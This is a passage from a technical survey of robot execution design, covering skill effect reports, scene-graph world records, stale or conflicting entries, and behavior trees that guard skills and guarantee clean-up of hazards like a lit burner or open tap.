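| Still running | Processes that will continue if nobody acts, with their rate if known |
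| Uncertain | Anything the skill may have changed that no sensor has checked |
| Evidence | The reading behind each entry and the sensor that produced it |
| Time | When the skill started and ended, when each running process began, and when the sensors took their readings |

A VLA outputs only motor commands, so ordinary software around it has to assemble the report. *SkillWrapper* (2025) provides a useful definition for this. It represents the change between two states, Δ(s, s′), as the facts that became true and the facts that stopped being true. The software can then work as follows:

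1. Before the skill starts, record the state *s* of everything nearby that the sensors can check.
2. When the skill ends for any reason, record the new state *s′* and calculate Δ(s, s′).
3. Remove the intended changes and the running processes that the contract lists. Whatever remains is a side change.
4. Take another set of readings two seconds later. If something is still changing, such as a rising water level, add it to "still running".
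5. Add any process the contract lists unless a reading shows that it has stopped. A steady flame can look the same in both images, so step 4 could miss it.
6. List everything the skill could have affected but no sensor could check as uncertain.

A skill's report must distinguish "none" from "unknown". For example, if the camera cannot capture the floor, the report must not imply that the floor is dry. If the reporting software crashes, the executive should treat everything the skill could have affected as uncertain.

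When an entry in a skill's report is uncertain, the robot should look again. The planner in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning-Based Skill Insertions for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) does this by inserting an "observe" action after a skill whose effect is uncertain.

The evidence field could be modeled on the event log in *Skeptic* (2026), which organizes robot readings and depth images into a record of each action's outcome and each object's end state, such as where the gripper last released it. Storing the measurement with the conclusion lets the executive reject a conclusion based on an old image or a blocked camera.

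A PACTS skill, which predicts its own effects, could supply some entries. Quartey and colleagues found that its predictions closely matched the actual effects of its movements in simulation. Hidden objects can still cause errors, so the evidence field should mark these entries as predictions.

Suppose the builder has fitted a burner sensor and the robot carries an infrared thermometer. After a normal run of HEAT, the report might be:

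```
skill:            HEAT(pan), ended normally
intended change:  pan on the front burner: yes
                  water at 90 °C or hotter: yes
side changes:     oven glove is 10 cm closer to the front burner
still running:    front burner lit
uncertain:        rear burner
evidence:         pan, glove:    wrist camera, before and after
                  water:         infrared thermometer, 92 °C
                  front burner:  burner sensor, "on"
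                  rear burner:   no reading, pan blocks the camera
time:             started 08:00:00, burner lit 08:00:40
                  ended 08:06:10, last reading 08:06:12
```

The executive already has an open clean-up duty for the front burner, and the report confirms that this duty must stay open. The glove is a new problem, because HEAT's contract allows it to move only the pan, the water and the burner's controls. The planner now has to decide what to do about the glove, and the robot has to check the rear burner before it leaves.

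The planner needs only a short version of the skill's report, such as "front burner lit since 08:00:40, glove near flame, rear burner not checked". The lit-stove results in SafetyALFRED suggest that the planner may be more likely to act on a written line like this than on an image of the flame.

Now suppose that someone steps close to the arm during FILL, and the executive stops the skill five seconds after the tap opens:

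```
skill:            FILL(pan), stopped by the executive
intended change:  pan holds 1 litre: no, 0.7 litres and rising
                  tap closed: no
side changes:     none on the counter
still running:    tap open, about 6 litres a minute
uncertain:        whether the sink is plugged
                  whether the floor is dry
evidence:         water, tap:  head camera, level rose from
                               0.5 to 0.7 litres in 2 seconds
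                  counter:     head camera, before and after
                  sink plug:   no reading, pan blocks the camera
                  floor:       no reading, out of view
time:             started 07:55:00, tap opened 07:55:10
                  stopped 07:55:15, last reading 07:55:17
```

If FILL returned only "failure", the planner might run it again, even though its contract may assume that the tap is closed. The report shows that the tap has to be closed first. It also gives the executive a deadline, because the fifteen-litre sink will overflow at about 07:57:40 if it is plugged. FILL normally controls the tap but is no longer running, so the executive has to close it once the person is clear of the arm.

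### How many hazards a check would miss

A report is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and small error rates add up over a task. Suppose each skill call independently has a 5% chance of leaving a hazard, a figure invented for illustration. The benchmarks above reported higher rates, but they mostly measured whole episodes and included dangerous movements as well as lingering effects.

The chance that ten calls leave at least one hazard is:

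1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a check catches 90% of hazards, only 0.5% of calls leave one that it misses. The chance of at least one unnoticed hazard in ten calls is then:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That result depends on the check being equally likely to catch every hazard. In practice, whatever causes a skill to make a mistake may also hide the mistake from the check. If steam blocks the camera, for example, the VLA may turn the knob only partway and the success detector may miss the small flame that remains. Different assumptions about the check give very different results:

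| Assumption | Chance of at least one unnoticed hazard in ten calls |
|---|---|
| No check | 40% |
| Check catches 90% of all hazards | 4.9% |
| Check catches 90% of hazards in view, but half are out of view | 24% |
| Check catches everything in nine kitchens out of ten and nothing in the tenth | 4.0% on average, 40% in the tenth kitchen |
| Two independent checks, each catching 90% | 0.5% |
| Two checks whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 | 2.7% |
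| Two checks that miss exactly the same hazards | 4.9% |

The 24% shows why testing a check only on hazards that testers place in front of the camera can be misleading. A builder could measure a 90% catch rate in such a test, while the robot would catch only 45% of the hazards it actually leaves.

Across the ten kitchens, the average looks slightly better than it would if errors were independent, but one household has no protection. Repeating the check there would not help. The builder therefore has to examine each kitchen's results separately.

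For two checks that each miss a share *m* of hazards, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ · m · (1 − m)

With *m* at 10%, the chance that both checks miss is 1% if the misses are independent and 5.5% if their correlation is 0.5. A second model that uses the same camera image may therefore add little. A burner sensor is more useful because steam is unlikely to affect the sensor and the camera in the same way. *RoboRSI* (2026) describes a case in which a tool reported that it had released an object at its destination, and the planner declared success without any further check, although the task had failed.

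A check also produces false alarms. If it flags 5% of the calls that leave no hazard, then 100 calls produce about 4.5 correct alarms and 4.75 false ones, or roughly one alarm per ten-call task. This is acceptable if the robot only has to take a second look at the hob, but if every alarm summoned a person, many owners would probably turn the check off.

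## Keeping one shared record of the world

HEAT's effect report is only useful if the planner, the executive and later skills can still read it after HEAT has ended. A planner with a short memory can lose it, and a typical VLA can't store it. Many recent robots therefore maintain a scene graph, which records objects, their states and their relations as nodes and links.

### The kitchen as a graph

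Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning*, define a scene graph as:

G = (V, E, A)

*V* is the set of nodes. Each node represents a room, piece of furniture or object and stores its name, shape and size. *E* is the set of links, which record that one thing supports or contains another. *A* holds attributes, such as whether a cupboard is open.

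The hot-water task also needs an attribute for whether a burner is on. Just before HEAT starts, part of the graph might be:

```
kitchen                                        08:00:00
  hob
    front burner      off
    rear burner       off
  counter
    pan               1 litre of water, 15 °C
    cup               empty
    oven glove        clear of both burners
  robot               gripper empty
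```

After HEAT, with the changes from its effect report, it becomes:

```
kitchen                                        08:06:12
  hob
    front burner      ON since 08:00:40
      pan             1 litre of water, 92 °C
    rear burner       UNKNOWN, last read "off" at 08:00:00
  counter
    cup               empty
    oven glove        NEAR front burner
  robot               gripper empty
```

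The pan's link has moved from the counter to the front burner, and the glove has a new link to the burner. The other changes are in attributes, so a graph that stores only where things are would not record the flame. The graph in *SAGE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has this limitation. It contains five relations ("above", "on", "in", "grasp" and "next to"), and each step of a plan must change exactly one of them. HEAT could move the pan onto the burner, but the graph cannot represent lighting the burner.

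Each part of the robot should read and write different things:

| Part | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception software | Known objects, to match them with what the camera captures | Objects, positions and visible states |
| Software around a skill | The target's position and state | The effect report |
| Planner | A short summary and the open clean-up duties | Requests, such as more time for the burner |
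| Executive | The facts a skill assumes and the duties that block it | Duties opened and closed |

Most VLAs accept only an image and an instruction, so they can't read a graph. SAGE therefore turns the next planned graph into an edited picture of the scene, which its skill then tries to reproduce. The robot completed 93 of 120 trials in which the order of steps differed from its training, while two VLAs without such pictures completed none. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (2026) instead gives a learned skill the graph itself, as a memory of objects outside the camera's view. In the burner example, the executive can check the graph for CARRY and block the skill from starting.

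### Three ways to update and use the record

In the simplest design, a language model edits the graph. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (Dinesh and Park, 2025) describes a robot arm that uses three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the plan, Qwen2.5-VL finds objects in images, and GPT-4.1 carries out the plan by calling functions. One function adds an object to the graph and another edits an attribute. For example, if the robot takes the last item out of a box, GPT-4.1 should set the box's contents to "None".

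The researchers ran 70 trials of ten table-top tasks, such as sorting fruit and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They rated the graph updates as 100% correct on every task, although the robot completed only 75% of trials when tidying a table and 60% when one of the boxes started closed. With no errors in 70 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4% (at 95% confidence). The tasks also involved moving objects, which the model had just been told to do. Each node has a free-text field that could hold "burner lit", but only if GPT-4.1 writes it there, so this design depends on attention to side effects, which planners often lack.

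Yang and colleagues' system, EPoG, uses a belief graph, which combines observations with a language model's guesses. The graph starts with the rooms and furniture, and the model guesses where any missing objects are. The software then compares the belief graph with a goal graph and turns each difference into an action. If the cup is on a cabinet in the belief graph and on the coffee table in the goal graph, the robot has to pick it up and place it on the table. When the robot finds that a guess was wrong, the software makes a new guess and plans again.

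In 46 simulated homes, EPoG succeeded in 91.3% of trials, compared with 17.4% for a language model planning alone. A rule-based planner that first explored the whole house succeeded every time, but EPoG cut the travel distance by about 36%. The researchers attribute EPoG's failures to combinations of obstacles that its language model handled badly.

A robot that plans from the differences between its goal graph and its belief graph can leave the burner on. If the goal graph contains only a cup of hot water beside the person, the lit burner is not a difference to correct. Even if the goal includes "burner off", the robot does nothing when the belief graph contains a wrong guess that the burner is already off. EPoG's formal definition puts guessed links in the same set as observed ones, so a builder would need to label the guesses to tell them apart.

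The third design uses the graph to check a plan before the robot moves. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, call theirs a graph world model because it contains the preconditions and effects of nine actions, including switching an appliance on and off. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a plan.
2. The software applies each action to a copy of the graph, stopping if a precondition is false. It also checks the goal and a safety rule that the robot must close any container it opened and switch off any safety-critical appliance it switched on.
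3. If the correction follows directly from the action model, the software makes it. For instance, it adds a step to open the fridge before taking something out.
4. It returns any remaining errors to the language model, which gets up to five attempts in total.

A version of GAVEL that listed the hob as a safety-critical appliance could automatically add BURNER OFF to the plan FILL, HEAT, POUR, CARRY. But the rule sets no deadline, so BURNER OFF could still come after CARRY unless the builder also made "the burner is off" a precondition of CARRY.

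Wang and colleagues tested GAVEL on simulated household tasks:

| Planner | Test | Success alone | Success with GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 long single tasks | 41.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 instructions with two to five tasks each | 19.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 of those 500 instructions | 24.6% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 100 instructions | 38.6% | 99.4% |

Much of the gain comes from the repairs. When the software reported errors to Qwen3-8B but corrected none, the success rate on the single tasks was 76.4%. The researchers also tested a planner that, like EPoG, worked only from differences between graphs. It succeeded on 60.2% of the 500 instructions and failed on exactly those that required using an appliance to change something, such as running a dishwasher to clean a plate.

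These figures combine all kinds of error, so they don't show how often GAVEL caught an appliance left on. In the tests, each action had exactly the effects in the graph, so a knob could not be left partly open.

### MoMaStage leaves the hob out of the graph

A builder can also keep most of the world out of the planner's graph on purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MoMaStage*, do this for a mobile robot with two grippers. Its state is:

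c = (L, hˡ, hʳ)

*L* is the part of the room the robot is in, and hˡ and hʳ are what the left and right grippers hold. Each skill has a precondition and a rule for how it changes *c*. Before the robot moves, the software works through the plan and rejects it if, say, the left gripper would already be full when the robot needs it to pick up a plate.

Suppose the robot is at the hob with both grippers empty when HEAT begins. The state before and after HEAT is:

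before: (hob, empty, empty)

after: (hob, empty, empty)

HEAT has lit a burner and brought a litre of water almost to the boil, but the planner's graph hasn't changed. The software would approve CARRY because nothing in *c* rules it out.

Li and colleagues leave the state of receptacles, such as whether a cupboard is open, to the skills and their controllers to keep the graph easy to maintain and the prompts short. The design works well within its limits. On simulated household tasks with 12 to 20 steps, 96% to 100% of its plans were valid, compared with at most 35.3% for three other methods. On the hardest real-robot task, which averaged 17 steps, all ten plans were valid and the robot completed six.

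A valid plan here means one that exactly matches a reference sequence. If the reference mistakenly omitted BURNER OFF, a plan that included it would count as invalid.

The researchers also have evidence that short prompts help. GPT-5.4 nano's first plan was valid in 38% to 79% of trials when the prompt included only the skills and transitions relevant to the task, and in 20% to 43% when it included the whole graph. The software that checked the plan used the full set of rules in both versions, so the benefit came from shortening the prompt and is not a reason to leave the burner out of the record. A builder could extend the state to c = (L, hˡ, hʳ, D), where *D* is the set of open clean-up duties, and add one line to the prompt for each open duty.

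The skills can't hold the burner's state instead, because HEAT has already ended by the time it matters.

### Predictions stored as facts

Suppose the executive starts BURNER OFF, the skill returns, and the software records "front burner off" because that is the skill's intended result. If the knob turned only partway, the record is wrong, and every part of the robot that reads it will use the wrong burner state.

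One remedy is to check an action's result before recording it. *MessyMem* (2026) describes a robot memory in which a vision-language model examines images of each action and records the outcome. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further with Thea, whose software records an action's effects only after a separate evaluator confirms that the action succeeded.

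The evaluator's test covered 90 moments from three robots, 30 each from successful, failed and unfinished actions. It judged two of the failed actions and four of the unfinished ones to be successful, and it never misjudged a success. Each of these six errors could therefore make the graph record a change that had not happened.

If BURNER OFF failed in 10% of runs and the evaluator missed 6.7% of those failures, the graph would contain a false "off" after about one run in 150. For a robot that heats water twice a day, that is once every two and a half months, compared with once every five days without the check. The 6.7% is based on a small sample, two errors in 30, and the true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

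Thea's rule can also keep a true fact out of the graph. If HEAT lights the gas but the water doesn't get hot, the evaluator judges that HEAT failed, and the software records none of its effects. The graph then shows the burner as lit only if the camera detects that it is. As with the clean-up duties, the software should therefore accept a prediction as enough to mark the burner as on, but require a reading to mark it as off.

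### Entries that were true earlier

A record can also become wrong without the robot making a mistake. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, call a remembered fact stale if something outside the robot's control changed it after the robot observed it but before the robot needs it. Most of their 588 simulated episodes included a change partway through, such as an object being moved or covered. The planner received only what was currently visible and its last 16 actions, so it had to keep track of everything else itself.

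GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, recovered from 78.6% of the changes in table-top tasks and 81.4% in tasks that involved moving between rooms. The average across all the models was between 26% and 43%, depending on the type of change. Because these changes affected the task itself, the planner had more reason to discover them than it would to discover that someone had relit a burner it no longer needed.

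The loss of Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 probably involved an old entry too. Its software appears to have stored a false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, then acted on it later in the descent by shutting down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported this early shutdown as the "probable cause" and put the impact speed at about 50 mph. The review board that wrote JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found "compelling evidence" for it, according to SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE*. However, the board had no flight data to confirm this and could not rule out other failures.

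The lander's signal was false from the start, but a fresh reading at 40 metres would have shown that the legs were not touching anything. Similarly, the robot should take a new reading before any step that depends on a fact if the last reading could be out of date. Every entry therefore needs its own time, rather than one time per object, because a camera can capture the hob at 08:06 while the pan hides the rear burner, whose state the robot last read at 08:00.

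The builder can then decide how long to trust each entry. The times below are examples, not measured values:

| Entry | How long the robot may rely on it | What it becomes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Front burner is off | 30 seconds | Unknown |
| Route to the door is dry | 1 minute | Unknown |
| Cup is on the counter | 10 minutes | Unknown |
| Pan is hot | Until 35 minutes after the gas goes off | Cool enough to touch |
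| Front burner is on | Until a reading shows that it is off | Does not expire |

Reassuring facts expire, but dangerous ones stay until a reading or a reliable calculation shows they no longer hold. If "front burner is on" expired after 30 seconds like the others, the robot could lose track of the flame just by leaving the room. When "front burner is off" expires, the robot only has to look again before a step that needs the burner to be off.

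### Two writers, two answers

Several parts of the robot write to the record, so their entries can conflict. Suppose the BURNER OFF skill leaves a small flame. The burner sensor writes "on" at 08:07:40. One second later, the success detector, whose camera can't capture the flame, outputs "yes", and the software around the skill writes "off". If the record keeps only the latest entry, the planner and the executive will treat the burner as off.

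The record should instead keep both entries with their sources, and the builder should rank the sources in advance. For the burner, a sensor on the hob should outrank a camera image, and both should outrank a prediction. Until a new reading resolves the conflict, the executive should act as if the more dangerous value is correct.

Two entries for the same object can also conflict unnoticed if they have different names. Thea gives each object a fixed reference, such as "cup_2", so that every part of the system refers to the same cup. Without this, HEAT might record that "burner_1" is on while the perception software creates "burner_3" for the same burner and marks it as off. A kitchen has only a few burners, taps and appliances, so the builder can name them by hand when installing the robot.

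### Changes that nobody writes down

A record can be wrong even if every entry was correct and nobody touched anything. After POUR, the graph might contain "pan holds 0.75 litres". If the pan is back on the lit burner, the water boils away while the entry stays the same. At one kilowatt, the pan loses about 0.027 litres a minute, so a better entry is a formula:

V(t) = 0.75 − 0.027 · t

Here *t* is the number of minutes since the robot put the pan back. After 13 minutes, for example, the pan contains only about 0.4 litres. Whenever part of the robot reads the entry, the software can calculate the current value without a new observation.

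*ExoPredicator* (2025) builds such processes into the planner's model of the world. The planner can simulate processes that continue without the robot, such as water coming to the boil, and can choose to wait for them. The system also learns from failures. In one example, a plan ends with spilled water, and the system updates its model and finds a plan that works. The same kind of model could predict when the pan will boil dry, if it includes the burner and the planner simulates far enough ahead.

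Any such prediction depends on estimates like the burner's power, so the robot should use it only to decide when to look at the pan.

### A list that keeps the task open

With these additions, the entry for the burner after HEAT might be:

```
fact:      front burner is on
since:     08:00:40
source:    burner sensor
read at:   08:06:12
expires:   never, only an "off" reading ends it
process:   once boiling, pan loses 0.027 litres a minute
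duty:      turn off, owned by the executive, blocks CARRY
```

The executive should also keep open duties in a list outside the graph. Perception software regularly merges or deletes nodes, for example when it identifies two entries as the same object. A duty stored only on a deleted node would disappear with it. The list should be on disk so it survives a restart. A robot that starts up and finds an open duty for the burner should check the hob before it does anything else.

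The planner needs to receive this list at every call. In Thea, the planner gets a short summary of the graph and can look up the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that anything missing from the summary "costs one extra query, not a failure". That is true of a cup's colour, because a request for the red cup prompts the planner to look it up, but nothing prompts the planner to look up a burner that is missing from the summary.

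Thea also treats a task as finished when the language model stops requesting actions, and it clears its notes on the task when the next one begins. A planner that overlooked the burner could therefore end the task and then lose the notes about the burner, although the graph would remain. Thea's software already runs certain checks before an action, and the model cannot skip them. A builder could use such checks to enforce the rule that an open duty blocks CARRY and keeps the task from ending.

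## Building the execution layer with behavior trees

An open clean-up duty can keep CARRY from starting only if some software checks for it at the right moment. Many robots make such checks with a behavior tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the executive re-evaluates many times a second to decide which skill runs now. Game developers first used behavior trees to control characters, and roboticists adopted them because they are easy to read and have reusable parts. Like the older sequencers, a behavior tree turns off the burner only if somebody builds that in.

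### Ticks, return values and nodes

The executive starts each evaluation by sending a signal called a tick to the root of the tree, perhaps ten times a second. The tick passes down the branches to the leaves, which are either conditions or actions. A condition checks a fact, such as whether the burner is off. An action starts a skill or lets it continue. Each leaf returns SUCCESS, FAILURE or, if a skill needs more time, RUNNING. The nodes above the leaves combine these values:

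| Node | What it does | In the hot-water task |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Runs its children in order and fails as soon as one fails | FILL, then HEAT, then POUR, then CARRY |
| Fallback | Tries its children in order until one succeeds | If BURNER OFF fails, call a person |
| Parallel | Ticks all its children on every tick | Monitor the water level while HEAT runs |
| Decorator | Changes the result of its single child, or repeats it | Try HEAT up to three times |

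An ordinary sequence resumes at the running child on the next tick. *Guard Condition*, from the documentation of the small Python library bteng, describes a moving robot whose sequence checks that the path is clear, starts driving and doesn't check the path again. A reactive sequence starts from its first child on every tick, so a condition placed before a skill becomes a guard. If the condition turns false, the tree halts the skill.

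A parallel node may not work as an alternative. In bteng, once a child of a parallel node returns SUCCESS, it gets no more ticks until the whole node finishes, so a "burner off?" condition placed beside CARRY would run only once.

### A tree for the hot-water task

The simplest tree is the original plan:

```
Sequence
    FILL(pan)
    HEAT(pan)
    POUR(cup)
    CARRY(cup)
```

When CARRY returns SUCCESS, the sequence does too, even though the burner is still lit. Adding BURNER OFF between POUR and CARRY fixes the normal case. But if POUR fails because the cup tips over, the sequence returns FAILURE without reaching BURNER OFF.

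The next version adds two guards that the tree checks on every tick:

```
ReactiveSequence
    no stop requested?
    Sequence
        FILL(pan)
        HEAT(pan)
        POUR(cup)
        BURNER OFF
        ReactiveSequence
            no open duty blocks CARRY?
            CARRY(cup)
```

The condition "No stop requested?" fails if the planner cancels the task, a person presses the stop button, or the safety software detects someone too close to the arm. The guard on CARRY reads the executive's list of open duties instead of checking the burner's state directly. A reading of "off" expires after 30 seconds, and the robot may be unable to get a new one in the corridor, so a direct check could make it stop halfway with a cup of near-boiling water.

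Guards can stop the robot, but they don't clean up. If someone presses the stop button during POUR, this tree halts POUR and returns FAILURE with the gas on. The clean-up therefore has to sit outside the part of the tree that can fail:

```
Sequence
    ForceSuccess
        [the tree above]
    Fallback:  gripper empty?  /  PUT DOWN    /  CALL PERSON
    Fallback:  tap closed?     /  CLOSE TAP   /  CALL PERSON
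    Fallback:  burner off?     /  BURNER OFF  /  CALL PERSON
    nothing still needs action?
```

ForceSuccess is a decorator that returns SUCCESS whether its child succeeds or fails, so the outer sequence always goes on to the clean-up. Each fallback first checks whether there is anything to do, so the robot doesn't try to turn off a burner that is already off. If the skill fails, the robot calls a person.

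CALL PERSON has to return SUCCESS as soon as it has sent the alert. If it returned FAILURE, the outer sequence would end, and a stuck tap would keep the robot from turning off the gas. The final condition then makes the root return FAILURE if the tap or burner still needs attention.

In the normal case, the tree runs as follows:

| Event | What the tree does next | Burner |
|---|---|---|
| FILL returns SUCCESS | Starts HEAT | Off |
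| HEAT returns SUCCESS | Starts POUR | Lit |
| POUR returns SUCCESS | Starts BURNER OFF | Lit |
| BURNER OFF returns SUCCESS after a new reading | Starts CARRY and checks its guard on every tick | Off |
| CARRY returns SUCCESS | Checks gripper, tap and burner, and runs no clean-up skill | Off |

Now suppose that someone steps close to the arm halfway through FILL, as in the earlier effect report:

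| Time | What the tree does | Tap |
|---|---|---|
| 07:55:00 | The stop check succeeds and FILL starts | Closed |
| 07:55:10 | FILL returns RUNNING | Open |
| 07:55:15 | The stop check fails, the tree halts FILL, and the outer sequence moves on | Open |
| 07:55:16 | "Tap closed?" fails, and CLOSE TAP waits for the person to step back | Open |
| 07:55:27 | CLOSE TAP starts to move the arm | Open |
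| 07:55:35 | CLOSE TAP returns SUCCESS, and the remaining checks succeed | Closed |

The tap ran for 25 seconds and released 2.5 litres into a sink that holds 15. If the person had stayed beside the arm, a one-minute limit on CLOSE TAP would have made the robot call for help more than a minute before a plugged sink overflowed. The root returns SUCCESS in this case even though nobody got water, because ForceSuccess converts the failure to SUCCESS. The executive must therefore store the task's real result separately and pass it to the planner.

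A planner that cancels a task must do so through the stop check. If it halts the root instead, it also halts the clean-up.

### Who closes the tap when FILL halts

*VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2025) calls the library BehaviorTree.CPP the de facto standard for robots that run ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework. According to the library's ROS-hosted reference pages, an action that takes time has three callbacks, which are functions the library calls automatically: `onStart` when the action begins, `onRunning` on later ticks, and `onHalted` if the tree interrupts the action.

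FILL's `onHalted` callback should stop the arm and start the effect report. It is a poor place to run a learned skill that closes the tap, because the callback returns no status and so can't report whether the tap closed. If the callback waits for the arm to finish, the rest of the tree, including the guards, waits too. With an electric valve, the callback could send the command to close, but a manual tap needs a separate CLOSE TAP action that the tree can tick, guard and retry. FILL is responsible for the tap while the action is running, and the executive's clean-up branch takes over when FILL halts.

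The burner has a different problem. Faconti (2025) states in the reference documentation for the library he maintains that a control node sends the halt signal only to children that are RUNNING. HEAT has already returned SUCCESS by the time POUR is running, so interrupting POUR does not call HEAT's `onHalted`. A builder who put "turn off the gas" in that callback could test it by interrupting HEAT, see the flame go out and wrongly conclude that the clean-up also works when POUR is interrupted.

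A halted action also doesn't return a value showing how it ended. In the library's GitHub issue *Handle a halted node differently than a preempted node*, a user contrasts this with SMACH, an older robotics tool whose actions return whether they succeeded, failed or were preempted. The wrapper around FILL therefore has to record the interruption.

Libraries offer several ready-made clean-up mechanisms, which differ in when they run:

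| Mechanism | When it runs | Burner lit by HEAT |
|---|---|---|
| `onHalted` in BehaviorTree.CPP | When the tree interrupts that action | Stays lit if HEAT has already finished |
| TryCatch in BehaviorTree.CPP | After a failure or a halt | Stays lit if the task succeeds |
| Finally in BehaviorTree.CPP | Meant to run however the task ends | Should go off |
| `eventually` in py_trees | Once, however the task ends | Goes off only if one tick is enough |

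BehaviorTree.CPP's *Releases* says that version 4.9.0 added TryCatch, which many users had requested. TryCatch suits an action that the plan normally undoes itself. It is the wrong choice for the original four-step plan because a successful run skips the clean-up. Faconti's *behaviortree_cpp* lists a newer node, Finally, added in version 4.11.0 on 8 November 2026 for "guaranteed cleanup". A builder should still test whether Finally lets a skill that takes many ticks finish after someone halts the whole tree.

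The Python library py_trees has an idiom called `eventually`, which gives a clean-up action a single tick when the main task ends or something interrupts it. One tick is enough to send a command to an electric valve, but not to move an arm to a knob. A longer variant, `eventually_swiss`, gives the clean-up many ticks after the main task succeeds or fails, but a higher-priority branch can interrupt it like any other part of the tree. Such interruptions are routine, and py_trees_ros' *Tutorials* use a low battery as an example reason to interrupt the current action.

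Clean-up can also be necessary between attempts, as when HEAT opens the gas but fails to light it. Intrinsic, a robotics software company, documents a pattern that combines a retry, a fallback and a node that always fails:

```
Retry, up to 3 attempts
    Fallback
        HEAT(pan)
        Sequence
            CLOSE GAS VALVE
            Fail
```

When HEAT fails, the fallback closes the valve. The Fail node then makes the fallback return FAILURE, so the retry starts HEAT again. Without Fail, closing the valve would count as success, and the robot would go on to pour cold water.

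Updating the library can change how guards behave. ROS's *Changelog for package behaviortree_cpp* records that version 4.7.0, from April 2025, changed the Precondition node to check its condition only once. A tree that relied on repeated checks could therefore load as before but miss a condition that became false after the first check. Two years earlier, according to ROS, version 4.3.3 fixed a bug in how control nodes called `onHalted`. Until version 4.11.0, Faconti notes, the library silently ignored an attribute named `_onlyIf`. After every update, the builder should make each guard fail on purpose while its skill is running.

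### What the return values leave out

Like a success detector's "yes", a tree's SUCCESS doesn't show what side effects occurred. The wrapper around HEAT therefore has to write its effect report to the shared record, where conditions such as "burner off?" can read it. The clean-up branch above checks only the gripper, tap and burner, so the executive also has to report side effects, such as a displaced oven glove, to the planner.

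Conditions that run only between actions can miss slow changes. Suppose the person asks the robot to keep the water hot for half an hour, and the tree does this with one long WAIT action. A pan holding three quarters of a litre boils dry before the tree ticks the next condition. The builder needs to put a guard around WAIT that compares the estimated water level with a minimum.

At ten ticks a second, such a guard has to return in less than a tenth of a second, but a vision-language model may need several seconds to judge an image. The builder can run the model separately and have it write its results to the record. The guard then reads the latest entry and fails if the entry is too old.

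### When a language model writes the tree

In the designs described so far, a person writes the tree. Several systems give this job to a language model so that the robot can handle requests nobody prepared for. *From Dialogue to Execution* (Suzuki, Hori and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for a two-armed robot that makes smoothies. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafts a tree and lists questions about missing information. Three language-model agents answer the questions their instructions cover, and the user answers the rest. The model then revises the tree, and each action in it runs its own learned policy.

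After each action, a vision-language model compares images from before and after and decides whether a condition such as "the strawberry is in the blender" holds. If it doesn't, the tree tries the action again, up to three times in total, and then notifies staff. The robot completed a smoothie run with replica fruit and an unpowered blender. The individual actions varied widely in reliability, with ten trials each:

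| Action | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Insert strawberry | 3 |
| Insert banana | 6 |
| Insert kiwi | 6 |
| Close blender lid | 7 |
| Switch blender on | 10 |
| Switch blender off | 10 |

If the attempts are independent, an action that works with probability *p* succeeds within three attempts with probability:

1 − (1 − p)³

For the strawberry, this gives 66%. Suzuki and colleagues multiplied such figures across the whole tree and estimated a 34% chance of completing the task, or 6% if the user wants six strawberries. Ten successes in ten trials with the switch are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

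These estimates assume that the conditions are always right, and the researchers did not measure how often the vision-language model misjudged one. They note that a false FAILURE uses up at most the remaining attempts, while the damage from a false SUCCESS is "bounded by nothing". Retries also give the model more chances to return a false SUCCESS. If it wrongly passes 10% of failed strawberry attempts, the tree moves on without the strawberry in 7% of runs with one attempt and 14% with three. The researchers recommend returning FAILURE when the model is uncertain. That is safe for a strawberry, but if the condition is "burner off?", another attempt may open the gas, so the robot needs a new burner reading before it retries.

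As with the burner, the robot switches the blender on, waits and switches it off. In the published design, the model can build trees from sequences, fallbacks, parallel nodes and decorators that repeat, retry or delay, but it has no reactive sequence or clean-up node. The tree can switch off the blender as an ordinary step, but it has no direct way to require this if something interrupts the wait.

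In Wake and colleagues' earlier system, what the robot can confirm about its goal depends on where it looks. GPT-4o wrote a tree for clearing cups from a café table and also judged free-text conditions such as "cup contains liquid". The robot removed every cup in all ten trials and chose the right branch in eight. In the other two, GPT-4o mistook a coffee stain in an empty cup for liquid. Newer models may well avoid that error, but better vision would not fix a weakness in the tree's template. The robot repeats its main sequence until a visual check at one chosen location confirms the goal. For the hot-water task, that location would be beside the person, where the camera can see the cup but not the state of the hob.

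A person can review a generated tree before the robot runs it, and Wake and colleagues built an editor for this. However, a review covers only that tree. Suzuki and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash generate three trees for the same cocktail request, with a person answering all the model's questions. The trees differed by an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The model ran at a setting that encourages variety, but a builder still can't approve one tree and assume the next will have the same guards.

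Software can check every tree for format errors, but a correctly formatted tree may still lack a guard. Sathi and Tiwari (2026) measured both problems in *ORDER*, using 82 scenes from an invented world with its own rules for handling objects safely. Whenever a scene contained a stack, the tree had to check whether the robot could reach the object it needed.

| Model | Valid trees | Scenes with a stack where the tree had the guard |
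|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on texts about the invented world | 86.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on more varied material and then on example trees | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on example trees | 100% | 100% |

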